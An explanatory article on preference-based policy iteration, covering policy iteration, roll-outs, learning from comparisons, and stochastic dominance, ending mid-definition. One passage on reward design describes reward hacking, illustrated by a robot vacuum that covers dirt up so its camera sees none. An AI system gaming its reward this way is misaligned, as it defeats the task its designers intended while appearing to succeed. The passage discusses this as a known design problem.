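# Preference-based policy iteration: reinforcement learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards

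## Rewards, returns and policy iteration

Preference-based policy iteration (PBPI) is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Most such programs learn from a numerical reward that measures how good each result was, but PBPI learns from comparisons. The learner tries several actions in a given situation, compares them in pairs to see which did better, and uses the results to train a rule that ranks the actions from most to least promising. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) proposed the method, which modifies an older algorithm that uses numerical rewards, approximate policy iteration with roll-outs.

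### States, actions and returns

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states, which are the situations the learner can be in, and a set of actions it can choose from (finite here). When the learner takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the learner receives a reward, a number that may be negative. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a, not on how the learner reached s. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process.

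A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Running a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and along with it a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, and so on. The return is the sum of those rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards get. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which makes sense only if the run ends or the rewards eventually stop.

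Because the environment is random, one policy can produce many different returns from the same start. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return of starting in s and following π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in s first and following π from then on. The two fit together in a simple way, with r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward and s′ for the next state:

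Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)]

An optimal policy has the highest possible state value in every state at once. Every finite Markov decision process with discounting has at least one such policy.

For example, a street vendor might have two possible pitches, a quiet corner that earns 1 a day and a busy square that earns 2. Each day she can sell where she is or move to the other pitch, and moving costs her that day's income. If her policy is always to sell where she is and γ = 0.9, her return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the corner and 20 from the square. If she instead starts at the corner, moves on the first day and then follows her policy, her rewards are 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on, and her return is 0.9 × 20 = 18. This return is the action value of moving from the corner under the policy of always selling.

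### Exact policy iteration

Policy iteration, which dates from 1960, finds an optimal policy by alternating two steps. The evaluation step computes the action values of the current policy in every state. The improvement step then builds a new policy that takes, in each state, the action with the highest value. Computer scientists call this second step greedy, since it picks whatever looks best right now and trusts the action values to account for the future. For the vendor who always sells, evaluation gives these action values:

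| State | Sell | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 10 | 18 |
| Square | 20 | 9 |

The greedy policy moves from the corner to the square and sells there. Evaluating this new policy gives a value of 18 for the corner and 20 for the square. Selling at the corner for one day before moving would now yield 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, less than 18, and leaving the square would yield 16.2, less than 20. The greedy step therefore changes nothing, and the procedure stops.

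By the policy improvement theorem, the improvement step never produces a worse policy. If a policy π′ satisfies Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s, then taking π′'s action once and following π afterward is at least as good as following π throughout. The theorem shows that V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) then holds in every state, so following π′ permanently is also at least as good as following π.

The proof switches the learner over one step at a time. Suppose the learner uses π′ for the first action only. By assumption the expected return does not fall. The first action leads to some state s₁, where the same assumption holds, so using π′ for the second action too does not lower the expected return either. Repeating the argument gives a chain in which π′ chooses the actions for longer and longer:

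V^π(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γV^π(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V^π(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s)

The greedy policy always meets the condition, because the best action in a state is at least as good as the one π chooses. If the greedy step gives no strict improvement in any state, π is already optimal. A finite problem has finitely many policies, so the loop must end.

The improvement step uses the table only to order the actions within each state. At the corner, the vendor moves because 18 is more than 10, and would also move if the two values were 10.1 and 10, or 5,000 and 10. Applying a strictly increasing function to the action values of each state, even a different function for every state, leaves the greedy policy unchanged. The step also doesn't compare the corner with the square. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a learner does not need precise degrees of utility to act optimally. The theorem requires even less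 than the full order. For a policy that picks one action per state, V^π(s) is the value of the action that π picks, so the condition compares only the new action with the old one. Swapping an action for a better one helps even if a third action would have been better still.

Policy improvement depends only on the order of the actions, so a version of policy iteration based on comparisons is conceivable. But the actions are ordered by expected return, and computing an expectation takes the sizes of the returns as well as their ranking. A method without numerical rewards therefore needs another way to decide which action ranks first.

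### Roll-outs and the resettable simulator

Exact policy iteration requires the full table of transition probabilities and rewards, and enough memory to store a value for every state. Neither requirement is practical for a problem the size of backgammon, which has around 10²⁰ states. Approximate policy iteration still alternates between evaluation and improvement, but uses estimates where exact computation is infeasible.

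One way to estimate an action value is with roll-outs. The program puts the environment into state s, takes action a, and then follows the current policy π, up to a limit of T steps. It adds up the discounted rewards from each run and averages the totals over K runs to estimate Q^π(s, a). The program must be able to run the environment repeatedly from the same state, but it doesn't need a formula for the value of a state.

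The cut-off T, called the horizon, can change which action the greedy step chooses. If the vendor judges her options at the corner over two days, selling yields 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and moving yields 0 + 1.8 = 1.8, so she stays. Over three days the totals are 2.71 and 3.42, so she moves. Both pairs of totals are far below the true values of 10 and 18, but the three-day totals are in the right order, which is all the greedy step requires.

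Roll-outs rest on the strong assumption that the learner has a resettable simulator, a model of the environment that it can start from any state as often as it likes. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout sampling approximate policy iteration*, call this a generative model, as does most of the literature. The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities, because the simulator can be a black box that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. Even so, many problems do not meet the assumption. A chess program can return to a position repeatedly and try a different move each time, but a doctor without a credible model of the disease cannot return a patient to the first month of treatment to see how the other drug would have worked.

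### Policy iteration as classification

Roll-outs give value estimates only for the states where they are run, but a policy must choose an action in every state. The usual solution was to fit a function to the estimated values and derive the policy from it. In *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) proposed learning the policy directly, without a value function. A policy assigns each state one of a few actions, just as a classifier assigns each input one of a few labels, so any off-the-shelf classifier can serve as a policy once it is trained on suitable data.

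Part of Lagoudakis and Parr's motive was that values had proved awkward to fit in practice. In their companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, they observe that the fitting methods typically minimise squared error, while the known performance guarantees depend on the largest error in any state. Adding a new descriptive feature to the value function could therefore make the resulting policy surprisingly worse.

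In each round of their algorithm, the program samples a set of states. For every action in each state, it runs K roll-outs under the current policy and averages the returns. A two-sample t-test then checks whether the action with the highest average return is significantly better than each of the others. If it is, the program stores the state and that action as a training example. After going through all the states, the program trains a classifier on these examples, and the classifier becomes the policy for the next round. The program stops when a new policy does no better than the last.

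Versions differ in how they handle states without a clear winner. Lagoudakis and Parr also stored negative examples, which are pairs of a state and a clearly bad action, and they could extract these even when several good actions tied for best. The variant that Cheng and colleagues started from stores only the winner and discards the state if there is none. Under that rule, a state with two equally good actions and one terrible one yields no training data, even if the roll-outs clearly show which action is terrible.

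Lagoudakis and Parr tried the method on two problems, and it worked on both. In the inverted pendulum task, the program must keep a pole upright by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. Starting from random behaviour, they needed only one or two rounds to get policies that balanced the pole, using roughly 200 sampled states. Learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometre away took about 5,000 states when they sampled uniformly, and as few as 1,000 when they sampled states that the improved policy was likely to visit. The bicycle results were sensitive to the classifier's settings. They also relied on a hand-shaped reward that gave the rider credit at each step for getting closer to the target.

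Approximation also removes the theoretical guarantee of improvement. The policy improvement theorem assumes correct action values and a new policy that is at least as good as the old one in every state. A classifier trained on noisy estimates from a few hundred states is not certain to meet either condition, so a round can make the policy worse, and the procedure may never converge. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis report that in practice it tends to reach good policies within a few rounds.

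The 2003 algorithm runs the same number of roll-outs for every action in every sampled state. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis found that most of this computation went into states where the actions were equally good, or so nearly equal that separating them would have taken a prohibitive number of roll-outs. More went into states where the best action was obvious long before the roll-outs ended. They treated the choice of which state to sample next as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. Their most successful rule favours states with a large gap between the best and second-best actions, and states that the program has sampled little. Once one action is convincingly the best in a state, the program saves the example and replaces the state with a new one.

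They changed the test for a winner as well, on the ground that the t-test assumes normally distributed errors, which returns need not have. Their replacement assumes only that the difference between two actions' returns lies within a known range of width b. With c roll-outs per action, A actions and a tolerated error probability δ, the program accepts the leader when its estimated lead over the runner-up is at least

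b · √( ln((A − 1)/δ) / 2c )

For three actions, a range of 1 and δ = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 is enough after 6 roll-outs per action, whereas a lead of 0.1 needs 150. Raising the range from 1 to 100 multiplies both roll-out counts by 10,000. In the mountain car task, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the theoretical range was about 100. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis used 1, because the first action rarely changed the final result by more than that. The formal guarantee therefore depends on a judgement about scale. It is also weaker than it looks, because the inequality behind it covers a single test after a fixed number of roll-outs, while the program tests again after each new one.

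The new rules still needed far fewer roll-outs. On the pendulum, with 375 runs per method, the best of them had found 180 successful policies once each run had used 4,000 samples, about six times as many as the 2003 algorithm. Overall, they reported a reduction in roll-outs of up to a factor of ten. They also used the new statistical test in the old algorithm, so the gain came from allocating roll-outs better and not from the change of test.

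All of these versions use the numbers only before the classifier is trained. The program uses the size of the gap to decide whether to trust the winning action, then records only the winner. A state where the best action has a hundred times the value of the alternatives therefore has the same weight in training as one where it is barely better. Policy iteration by classification had thus already reduced its rewards to a judgment of which action is best. PBPI goes further by training on judgments about pairs of actions, which need not come from numbers.

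Such verdicts can rest on numerical, ordinal or partially ordered feedback, from strongest to weakest. Numerical feedback assigns a number to every outcome, so any two outcomes can be compared and the difference between them is meaningful. Ordinal feedback indicates which of two outcomes is better, or sorts outcomes into ordered grades, without showing how much better one is. Partially ordered feedback also leaves some pairs incomparable, as when one treatment shrinks a tumour more, the other is easier on the patient, and nobody is willing to trade one benefit against the other. A state may then have no action that beats all the others, even with unlimited roll-outs, and a program that waits for a clear winner would learn nothing from that state.

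## Why learn from comparisons instead of numbers

A ranking of outcomes gives a learner less information than a numerical reward, so giving up the numbers needs a reason. The usual argument is that many tasks have no natural numerical measure of success, so designers invent one, and the numbers they choose change which policy is best. People can often say which of two results is better even when they couldn't defend any particular number, so a learner should be able to work from those judgments.

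The claims about invented numbers are easy to support. The claim that people compare more reliably than they score has to be tested empirically, and recent studies mostly suggest that it is true, with some large reservations.

### Invented rewards

Some environments produce a number that can be used as a reward. A lift controller can count the seconds passengers wait, and a walking robot can measure how far it has walked. In robot football, though, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but no measurement gives how much less or more.

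Medicine has the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, simulated 1,000 patients who each received six monthly doses of chemotherapy. The simulation tracked each patient's tumour size and toxicity (harm to general health). A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both affect the risk of death. Standard reinforcement learning needs a single number for each month, so the researchers built one from four thresholds and eight utility scores. Death scored −60 and a cure +15, while lesser changes in tumour size and toxicity scored 5, 0 or −5. They made the penalty for death high because overall survival is the main endpoint in most late-stage trials, but this reason doesn't determine the exact value of 60.

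Anyone who chooses a numerical penalty for death also sets how much risk of death is acceptable for a cure, whether or not they work it out. With scores of 15 for a cure, −60 for death and 0 for no change, a treatment that kills with probability p and otherwise cures has an expected score of 15(1 − p) − 60p. This is above 0 when p is below 0.2, so maximizing the expected score means accepting up to a 20% risk of death for a cure. If death scored −600, the limit would be about 2.4%.

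Giving death a reward of minus infinity doesn't help. Every dose in the simulation leaves some risk of death, so every action would have an expected return of minus infinity and the greedy step could not rank them. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, use this case to show why designers choose arbitrary finite values instead. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how changing their numbers would affect the recommended treatments. Nobody had checked whether the results were sensitive to the scores.

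Designers still work this way. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies* describes a reward for dosing a drug against a slow-growing blood cancer, with weights of 10, 7 and 5 that the researchers fixed by design. In *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at each step is

−d/400 + (c − 5h)/100,000

where d is the radiation dose in grays, c the number of cancer cells killed and h the number of healthy cells killed. One extra gray thus costs as much as 250 dead cancer cells earn, and one dead healthy cell cancels five dead cancer cells. The researchers took this formula over from an earlier project.

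Wirth and colleagues identify four problems in reward design. Two are the infinite penalty and the need to trade off several goals. The third is shaping, where the reward has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, as in Lagoudakis and Parr's bicycle task. The fourth is reward hacking, where the learner collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Comparisons don't necessarily prevent this, since a person who judged the robot through the same camera would also prefer the run that hid the dirt.

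These problems don't arise in much of the research literature. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on standard benchmarks that come with a reward already defined. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

### The same order, a different best policy

A small example shows that getting the order of outcomes right is not enough. Suppose a task can end badly, moderately well or well. Policy A always gives the medium outcome. Policy B gives the bad outcome or the good one, each with probability one half. Two designers agree on the order of the outcomes but score them differently:

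| | Bad | Medium | Good | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First designer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second designer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The first designer's learner should choose B and the second designer's should choose A. More generally, if bad scores 0, good scores 1 and medium scores m, then A is better exactly when m is above one half. From the order of the outcomes, we can infer only that m is between 0 and 1.

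As shown earlier, applying an increasing function to the action values leaves the greedy policy unchanged, because action values are already averages and the function preserves their order. Here, however, the designers stretch the scores of individual outcomes before averaging, which can change the order of the averages. The only changes to the returns that always preserve this order are multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to them all, because the average then changes in the same way.

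The example works only if outcomes depend on chance and there are at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are bad and good, with scores b and g, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of b + p(g − b). This increases with p whenever g > b, so both designers would pick the same policy.

Comparing outcomes doesn't settle the choice between A and B either, because the medium outcome beats B's result half the time and loses to it the other half. The choice depends on how good the medium outcome is relative to the other two, and inventing a score means assuming this without evidence.

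### What people can compare

Wirth and colleagues sort comparisons by their objects, which can be actions, states or whole trajectories. The choice shifts work between the person who judges and the program that learns:

| Objects compared | What the judge must estimate | What the learner must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in the same state | The long-run result of each action | How to generalise to new states |
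| Two states | How well things can go from each state | Which actions lead to the better states |
| Two trajectories | Little, since the results are visible | Which states or actions made the difference |

A judgment about actions is useful only if the judge considers their long-term effects. An action that looks better for the next step may be worse over the whole task, and a learner cannot weigh a short-term advantage in one state against one in another. Researchers use trajectories most because they are the easiest to judge. Trajectories that begin in different states are harder to learn from, because the better one may have had an easier start. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. Roll-outs avoid this problem because they all start from the same state.

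Ordered grades also work, since any two different grades give a comparison, but you can't recover the grades from comparisons alone. A judge can keep several criteria separate and leave some pairs incomparable, as in the later cancer-treatment experiment with PBPI, where the criteria are tumour size and toxicity.

Chess players have produced feedback of this kind for decades. Annotators mark moves with one of six symbols:

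| ?? | ? | ?! | !? | ! | !! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | Bad | Dubious | Interesting | Good | Excellent |

Annotators mark positions on a separate scale of seven grades, from a decisive advantage for White through equality to a decisive advantage for Black. An eighth symbol means the position is unclear, so it has no place in the order. None of these symbols measures what share of games a player would win, but they do yield comparisons. In one annotated game, Black's thirteenth move, a pawn to g6, has a "?". The annotator gives "?!" to another pawn move, a5, and "??" to a capture on c2 that leaves Black in a lost position. Those symbols rank a5 first, g6 second and the capture third among actions in the same state.

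A move symbol rates an action relative to the other actions in the same state, while a position symbol rates the state itself. Suppose a player has one move that keeps a 20% chance of winning and many that keep none. That move deserves "!!", but the position after it is still bad. If another player overlooks a forced checkmate and plays a move that leaves an 80% chance of winning, the move deserves a "?", though the position is still good. A program that put both kinds of symbol on one scale would learn to prefer the 20% position to the 80% one. Researchers who later used annotated games as training data had to treat the two kinds of symbol separately.

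### Ratings against comparisons

For a long time, researchers largely assumed that people find comparing easier than scoring, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still describes this as an assumption. Several recent studies have tested it.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the answers at three levels of quality, so their intended order was known. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric (a checklist with points for each item) or compared the same answers in pairs. Comparisons ranked the better answer higher 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores and 50% for guessing. After pooling the judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics,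 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring.

The gap is large, but the rubrics were an unusually elaborate way to score answers. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality got the same points. A simple mark out of ten might have done better. The lawyers may also have been responding partly to length, since the better answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 matched pairs and asked returning lawyers to judge them. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the margin by which comparisons beat chance. Some of this effect may be legitimate, because a careful legal answer often needs more words.

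Simple ratings have a different weakness because people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports on experts who made aesthetic judgments using both ratings and comparisons. On a five-point scale, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores each gave at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove the effect of these differences if each expert is consistent, because a harsh judge and a generous one can still agree on which item is better. Agreement was slightly higher with comparisons, where the correlation between an expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings.

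One person's scale can also drift over time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied recordings of 50 people who watched programs learn three visual games and gave continuous scores from −1 to 1. Nearly identical behaviour got very different scores at different moments. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the program to focus on the task.

The method turns the scores into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, the pair counts as a tie. The method then trains a reward model on these comparisons. This model assigns a number to any stretch of behaviour and guides further learning once the person has left. The baseline, an earlier system called GUIDE, fits its reward model directly to the original scores.

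For the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests, training on comparisons beat training on scores in all three games. Both methods started from the same scores, so discarding the size of the differences and all comparisons across long stretches of time helped. Performance fell noticeably when Ji and Chen removed the short time window. With all 50 people, however, the comparison method did slightly worse than GUIDE in a treasure-hunting game. A second version, which judges each pair by a vote among the reward models of all 50 people, did best throughout and beat expert-designed rewards in two games. But each GUIDE model learned from one person, so part of that advantage may come from pooling many people's opinions rather than from using comparisons.

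Some evidence also favours ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants graded short stretches of simulated movement and generally did not find it difficult. Reward functions learned from their grades performed about as well as ones learned from simulated grades. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are far better at ordering the leading candidates once these have been identified. This favours using ratings to find the leading candidates and then comparisons to rank them.

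### Objections

Decision theorists have a standard way to measure how good the medium outcome is. They ask someone to choose between the medium outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise, then adjust p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.7, the medium outcome scores 0.7 on a scale where bad is 0 and good is 1, and policy A is better than policy B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such scores exist for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, so a numerical reward need not be arbitrary.

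But every answer in this procedure is a comparison, so the objection is a better argument for deriving numbers from comparisons than for writing them down directly. The questions can also be hard to answer. A doctor may have no stable answer when asked what risk of death they would accept to avoid two months of severe nausea. And the consistency conditions rule out incomparable outcomes, so the method fails for a judge who refuses to trade one criterion against another.

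An easier way to learn the strength of a preference is to ask for it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), people who compared two answers also said how much they would pay to get the better one. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer. The resulting error was 55.92% lower than with plain comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference between two hidden values. However, the same sum of money is worth more to some people than to others, so combining answers from different people can distort the result. Still, if people can express the strength of a preference this easily, recording only its direction wastes information.

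A related complaint is that a comparison carries very little information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, whereas a mark out of ten can convey up to 3.3 bits. Sorting ten items takes at least 22 yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case, but only ten ratings. However, Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can reliably transmit the extra information in a rating. How much the learner gains from a comparison also depends on the pair. If A beats B and C beats D, learning that B beats C fixes the order of all four, while learning that A beats C doesn't settle where B ranks relative to C and D.

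People can also compare more than two things at once. A full ranking of five items conveys up to 6.9 bits and contains ten pairwise comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface that lets users compare groups of behaviours. In ten sessions with expert users, policies trained with this interface had an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for ordinary pairwise comparison over the same amount of feedback time. The groupwise interface did better in seven of the ten sessions. Its average somewhat overstates the typical advantage, since a single policy with a reward above 2,500 contributed about a quarter of the total.

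Comparisons are noisy as well. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference ratings of audio needed three or four raters per item to become even moderately reliable. Collecting more judgments helps if their errors are independent. If each judgment is right two thirds of the time, the majority of 17 judgments is right about 92% of the time. About that many lawyers compared each pair of quality levels in *JudgmentBench*. More judgments don't correct errors that the judges share, such as a bias toward longer answers. The case for comparisons is that they are often less noisy than scores, but a learner that uses them still has to allow for mistakes.

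Finally, some tasks have a natural numerical reward. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, whether code passes its tests or whether a game ended in a win, so there is little reason to ask people for comparisons. Right-or-wrong results also avoid the spacing problem, because with two outcomes any scoring that puts success above failure favours the same policy. The number may still miss part of what people want, such as readable code. In the robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short animations of a robot's movements with each one's numerical return displayed above it. In some pairs, most of them chose the movement with the lower return because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect.

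## Preferences among trajectories, policies and actions

A person compares two trajectories after both have ended, but a learner has to choose an action before it knows how the trajectory will end. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and two colleagues, who had introduced PBPI together a year earlier, connected these judgments to the choice of action in a formal framework. It extends preferences among trajectories to policies, then uses the policies to rank the actions in each state.

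### Comparing trajectories

The only input is a relation between trajectories, where σ ⊒ σ′ means that trajectory σ is at least as good as σ′. Asking the question in both directions gives four possible results:

| σ ⊒ σ′? | σ′ ⊒ σ? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | σ is strictly better (σ ⊐ σ′) |
| No | Yes | σ′ is strictly better (σ′ ⊐ σ) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (σ ∼ σ′) |
| No | No | Incomparability (σ ⊥ σ′) |

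The relation must be transitive, meaning that if σ ⊒ σ′ and σ′ ⊒ σ″, then σ ⊒ σ″. It need not be complete, so some pairs may fall in the last row. Pairs compared by their returns never fall there, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore call the preference relation a partial order and the ordering by returns a total order.

Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference, but a slight improvement to one option distinguishes them. If a doctor is indifferent between two treatments and one becomes slightly better, the doctor must now prefer it, by transitivity. If the treatments are incomparable because the first leaves a smaller tumour and the second is less toxic, shrinking the tumour by another millimetre under the first still doesn't give the doctor a preference.

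### From trajectories to policies

An order on trajectories does not by itself order policies. The environment is random, so each policy produces a distribution over trajectories, and either of two policies may produce the better trajectory in a given run. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces each trajectory to its return and compares policies by their expected returns. Without numerical rewards, the learner cannot compute returns, so it has to compare the distributions themselves.

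For totally ordered outcomes, a standard way to do this is stochastic dominance. A distribution P dominates P′ if, for every outcome x, P is at least as likely as P′ to give x or something better. The three-outcome example from the previous section shows how it works. Policy A always gives the medium outcome and policy B gives bad or good with equal probability. Three further policies complete the table:

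| Policy | Bad | Medium | Good | At least medium | At least good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every outcome is at least bad, so only the last two columns matter. C dominates both A and B, since it is never lower in either column. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to reach at least medium and B is more likely to reach good.

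Dominance has a simple connection to invented scores. If bad scores 0, good scores 1 and medium scores m, the expected score of a policy is

m · P(at least medium) + (1 − m) · P(at least good)

Both weights are zero or more, so a policy that is at least as high in both columns has at least as high an expected score for every m between 0 and 1. If each policy is higher in one column, one has the higher expected score when m is near 1 and the other when m is near 0. So one policy dominates another exactly when every designer who accepts the order of the outcomes would rate it at least as highly. Dominance leaves A and B unordered because designers can disagree about them.

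Requiring every possible designer to agree is a strict condition. A policy that gives the good outcome 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time does not dominate A, because a designer could set m at 0.995. That caution may be right if the bad outcome is a patient's death, but most people would want the learner to accept a 1% risk of a late delivery.

### Increasing sets

When some trajectories are incomparable, thresholds of the form "x or something better" don't cover every standard a person might set. Someone might want at least one of two incomparable benefits without caring which. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore adopt an extension of dominance that Massey proposed in 1987, which replaces these thresholds with increasing sets. A set of trajectories Γ is increasing if, for each trajectory in it, it also contains every trajectory at least as good. P dominates P′ if P(Γ) ≥ P′(Γ)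 for every Γ in some chosen family of increasing sets.

Suppose a cancer treatment can shrink the tumour, keep the patient well, do both or do neither. Doing both is best, doing neither is worst, and the two single benefits are incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate dominance with two distributions over four outcomes, which can be applied to this case. The first treatment has a probability of 0.1 of doing neither, 0.2 of only shrinking the tumour, 0.2 of only keeping the patient well, and 0.5 of doing both. For the second, the probabilities are 0.4 of doing neither, 0.4 of only shrinking the tumour, 0.1 of only keeping the patient well, and 0.1 of doing both.

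| Increasing set | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Both benefits | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tumour shrinks | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Patient stays well | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least one benefit | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Any outcome | 1 | 1 |

The first treatment is at least as likely as the second to produce an outcome in each of these sets, so it dominates. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

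The result can depend on which increasing sets the family includes. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest using, for each trajectory, the set of all trajectories at least as good as it, plus the set of all trajectories and the empty set. In the table, this family leaves out "at least one benefit", because that set has no single worst outcome.

*Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, by Russell, shows that such an omission can lead to a bad choice. In its example, a writer wants good coffee and a quiet café. The first café offers both whenever it is open, but it is closed a third of the time, which wastes most of her day. The second always offers something: both benefits, only good coffee or only quiet, each with probability one third. The first café is more likely to provide both, with probability two thirds rather than one third. Each café has a two-thirds chance of providing good coffee and the same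 chance of providing quiet. The first café therefore dominates under the suggested family, even though it is the only one that can waste her day. If a wasted day is bad enough, she should obviously go to the second.

Adding the missing set solves the problem, since the second café always provides at least one benefit and the first does so only two thirds of the time. A broader fix is to test every increasing set. The wiki nLab defines the relation this way in *stochastic order*, except that it tests only open sets. Russell considers this test a good approximation but not correct in general. He recommends defining the relation by whether the random results of the two options can be paired, without changing either option's probabilities, so that the first option's result is never worse than the second's. He proves that the two definitions are equivalent for discrete distributions. His remaining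 counterexamples need uncountably many outcomes, so they don't affect a problem with a finite number of trajectories.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also want dominance to be transitive, and they cite Massey for two conditions on the family that guarantee it. The family must be *strongly separating*, meaning that whenever σ is not at least as good as σ′, some set in the family contains σ′ but not σ. It must also be a *determining class*, meaning that the probabilities of its sets determine the whole distribution.

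Transitivity needs neither condition. If P is at least as likely as P′ to land in each set, and P′ is at least as likely as P″, then P is at least as likely as P″. Strong separation ensures that two policies that each produce a single trajectory with certainty have the same order as those trajectories. A determining class ensures that two policies can dominate each other only if their distributions are identical, provided that trajectories the judge considers equal count as one outcome. The family that fails in the café example meets both conditions, so meeting them doesn't ensure a sensible order.

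### Optimal policies and layers of actions

Under dominance, a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better. In the table of five policies, C and D are both optimal. Neither dominates the other, because C is more likely to reach at least medium and D is more likely to reach good. Several policies can also be optimal under expected return, but only if their expected returns are equal. Dominance is a partial order, so optimal policies can be incomparable, and switching from one to another may matter a great deal.

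The optimal set contains the favourite policy of every designer who accepts the order and gives better outcomes strictly higher scores. If another policy strictly dominated the favourite, it would have a higher expected score, but the favourite already has the highest. Here, a designer who sets m above 0.2 favours C and one who sets it below 0.2 favours D. The framework therefore narrows the choice but doesn't select one policy from the optimal set. When goals conflict sharply, it may rule out very little, since a very aggressive treatment and a very gentle one can both be optimal.

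To rank the policies that aren't optimal, Fürnkranz and colleagues remove the optimal ones and look for the policies that nothing dominates among the rest. These form the second layer. Repeating the step produces a third layer and so on, a procedure known as Pareto ranking. The five policies fall into three layers:

| Layer | Policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, D |
| 2 | A, B |
| 3 | E |

A learner that treated the layers as a ranking by quality would be acting on preferences that nobody had expressed. D is a layer above A, for example, but neither dominates the other. A is in the second layer because C dominates it, not because of how it compares with D. If a designer set m at 0.9, A would have an expected score of 0.9 and D only 0.6. Policies in the same layer need not be equally good either.

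The ranking of policies also determines the ranking of actions. An action a is optimal in state s if at least one optimal policy takes a in s. It is second-best if no optimal policy takes it there but some policy in the second layer does, and so on for the lower layers. If the five policies above were five actions in a task with a single decision, they would keep the same layers. In a longer task, ranking one action means comparing policies that cover every state. Ten states and four actions already give more than a million policies that choose one action per state, so this definition is not a practical way to find good actions.

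States are ranked in a similar way, but based on trajectories instead of policies. A state is optimal if at least one undominated trajectory starts there. This definition ignores probability, so a state that always leads to the best possible trajectory shares the top rank with one that leads to it once in a million runs. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a learner should expect a good outcome from that state.

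### Which action wins more often

The 2011 paper defines preferences between actions more directly. Cheng and colleagues let t(a) be the random trajectory that results from taking action a in state s and following the current policy π afterwards. Action a is then preferred to action b if

P(t(a) ⊐ t(b)) > P(t(b) ⊐ t(a))

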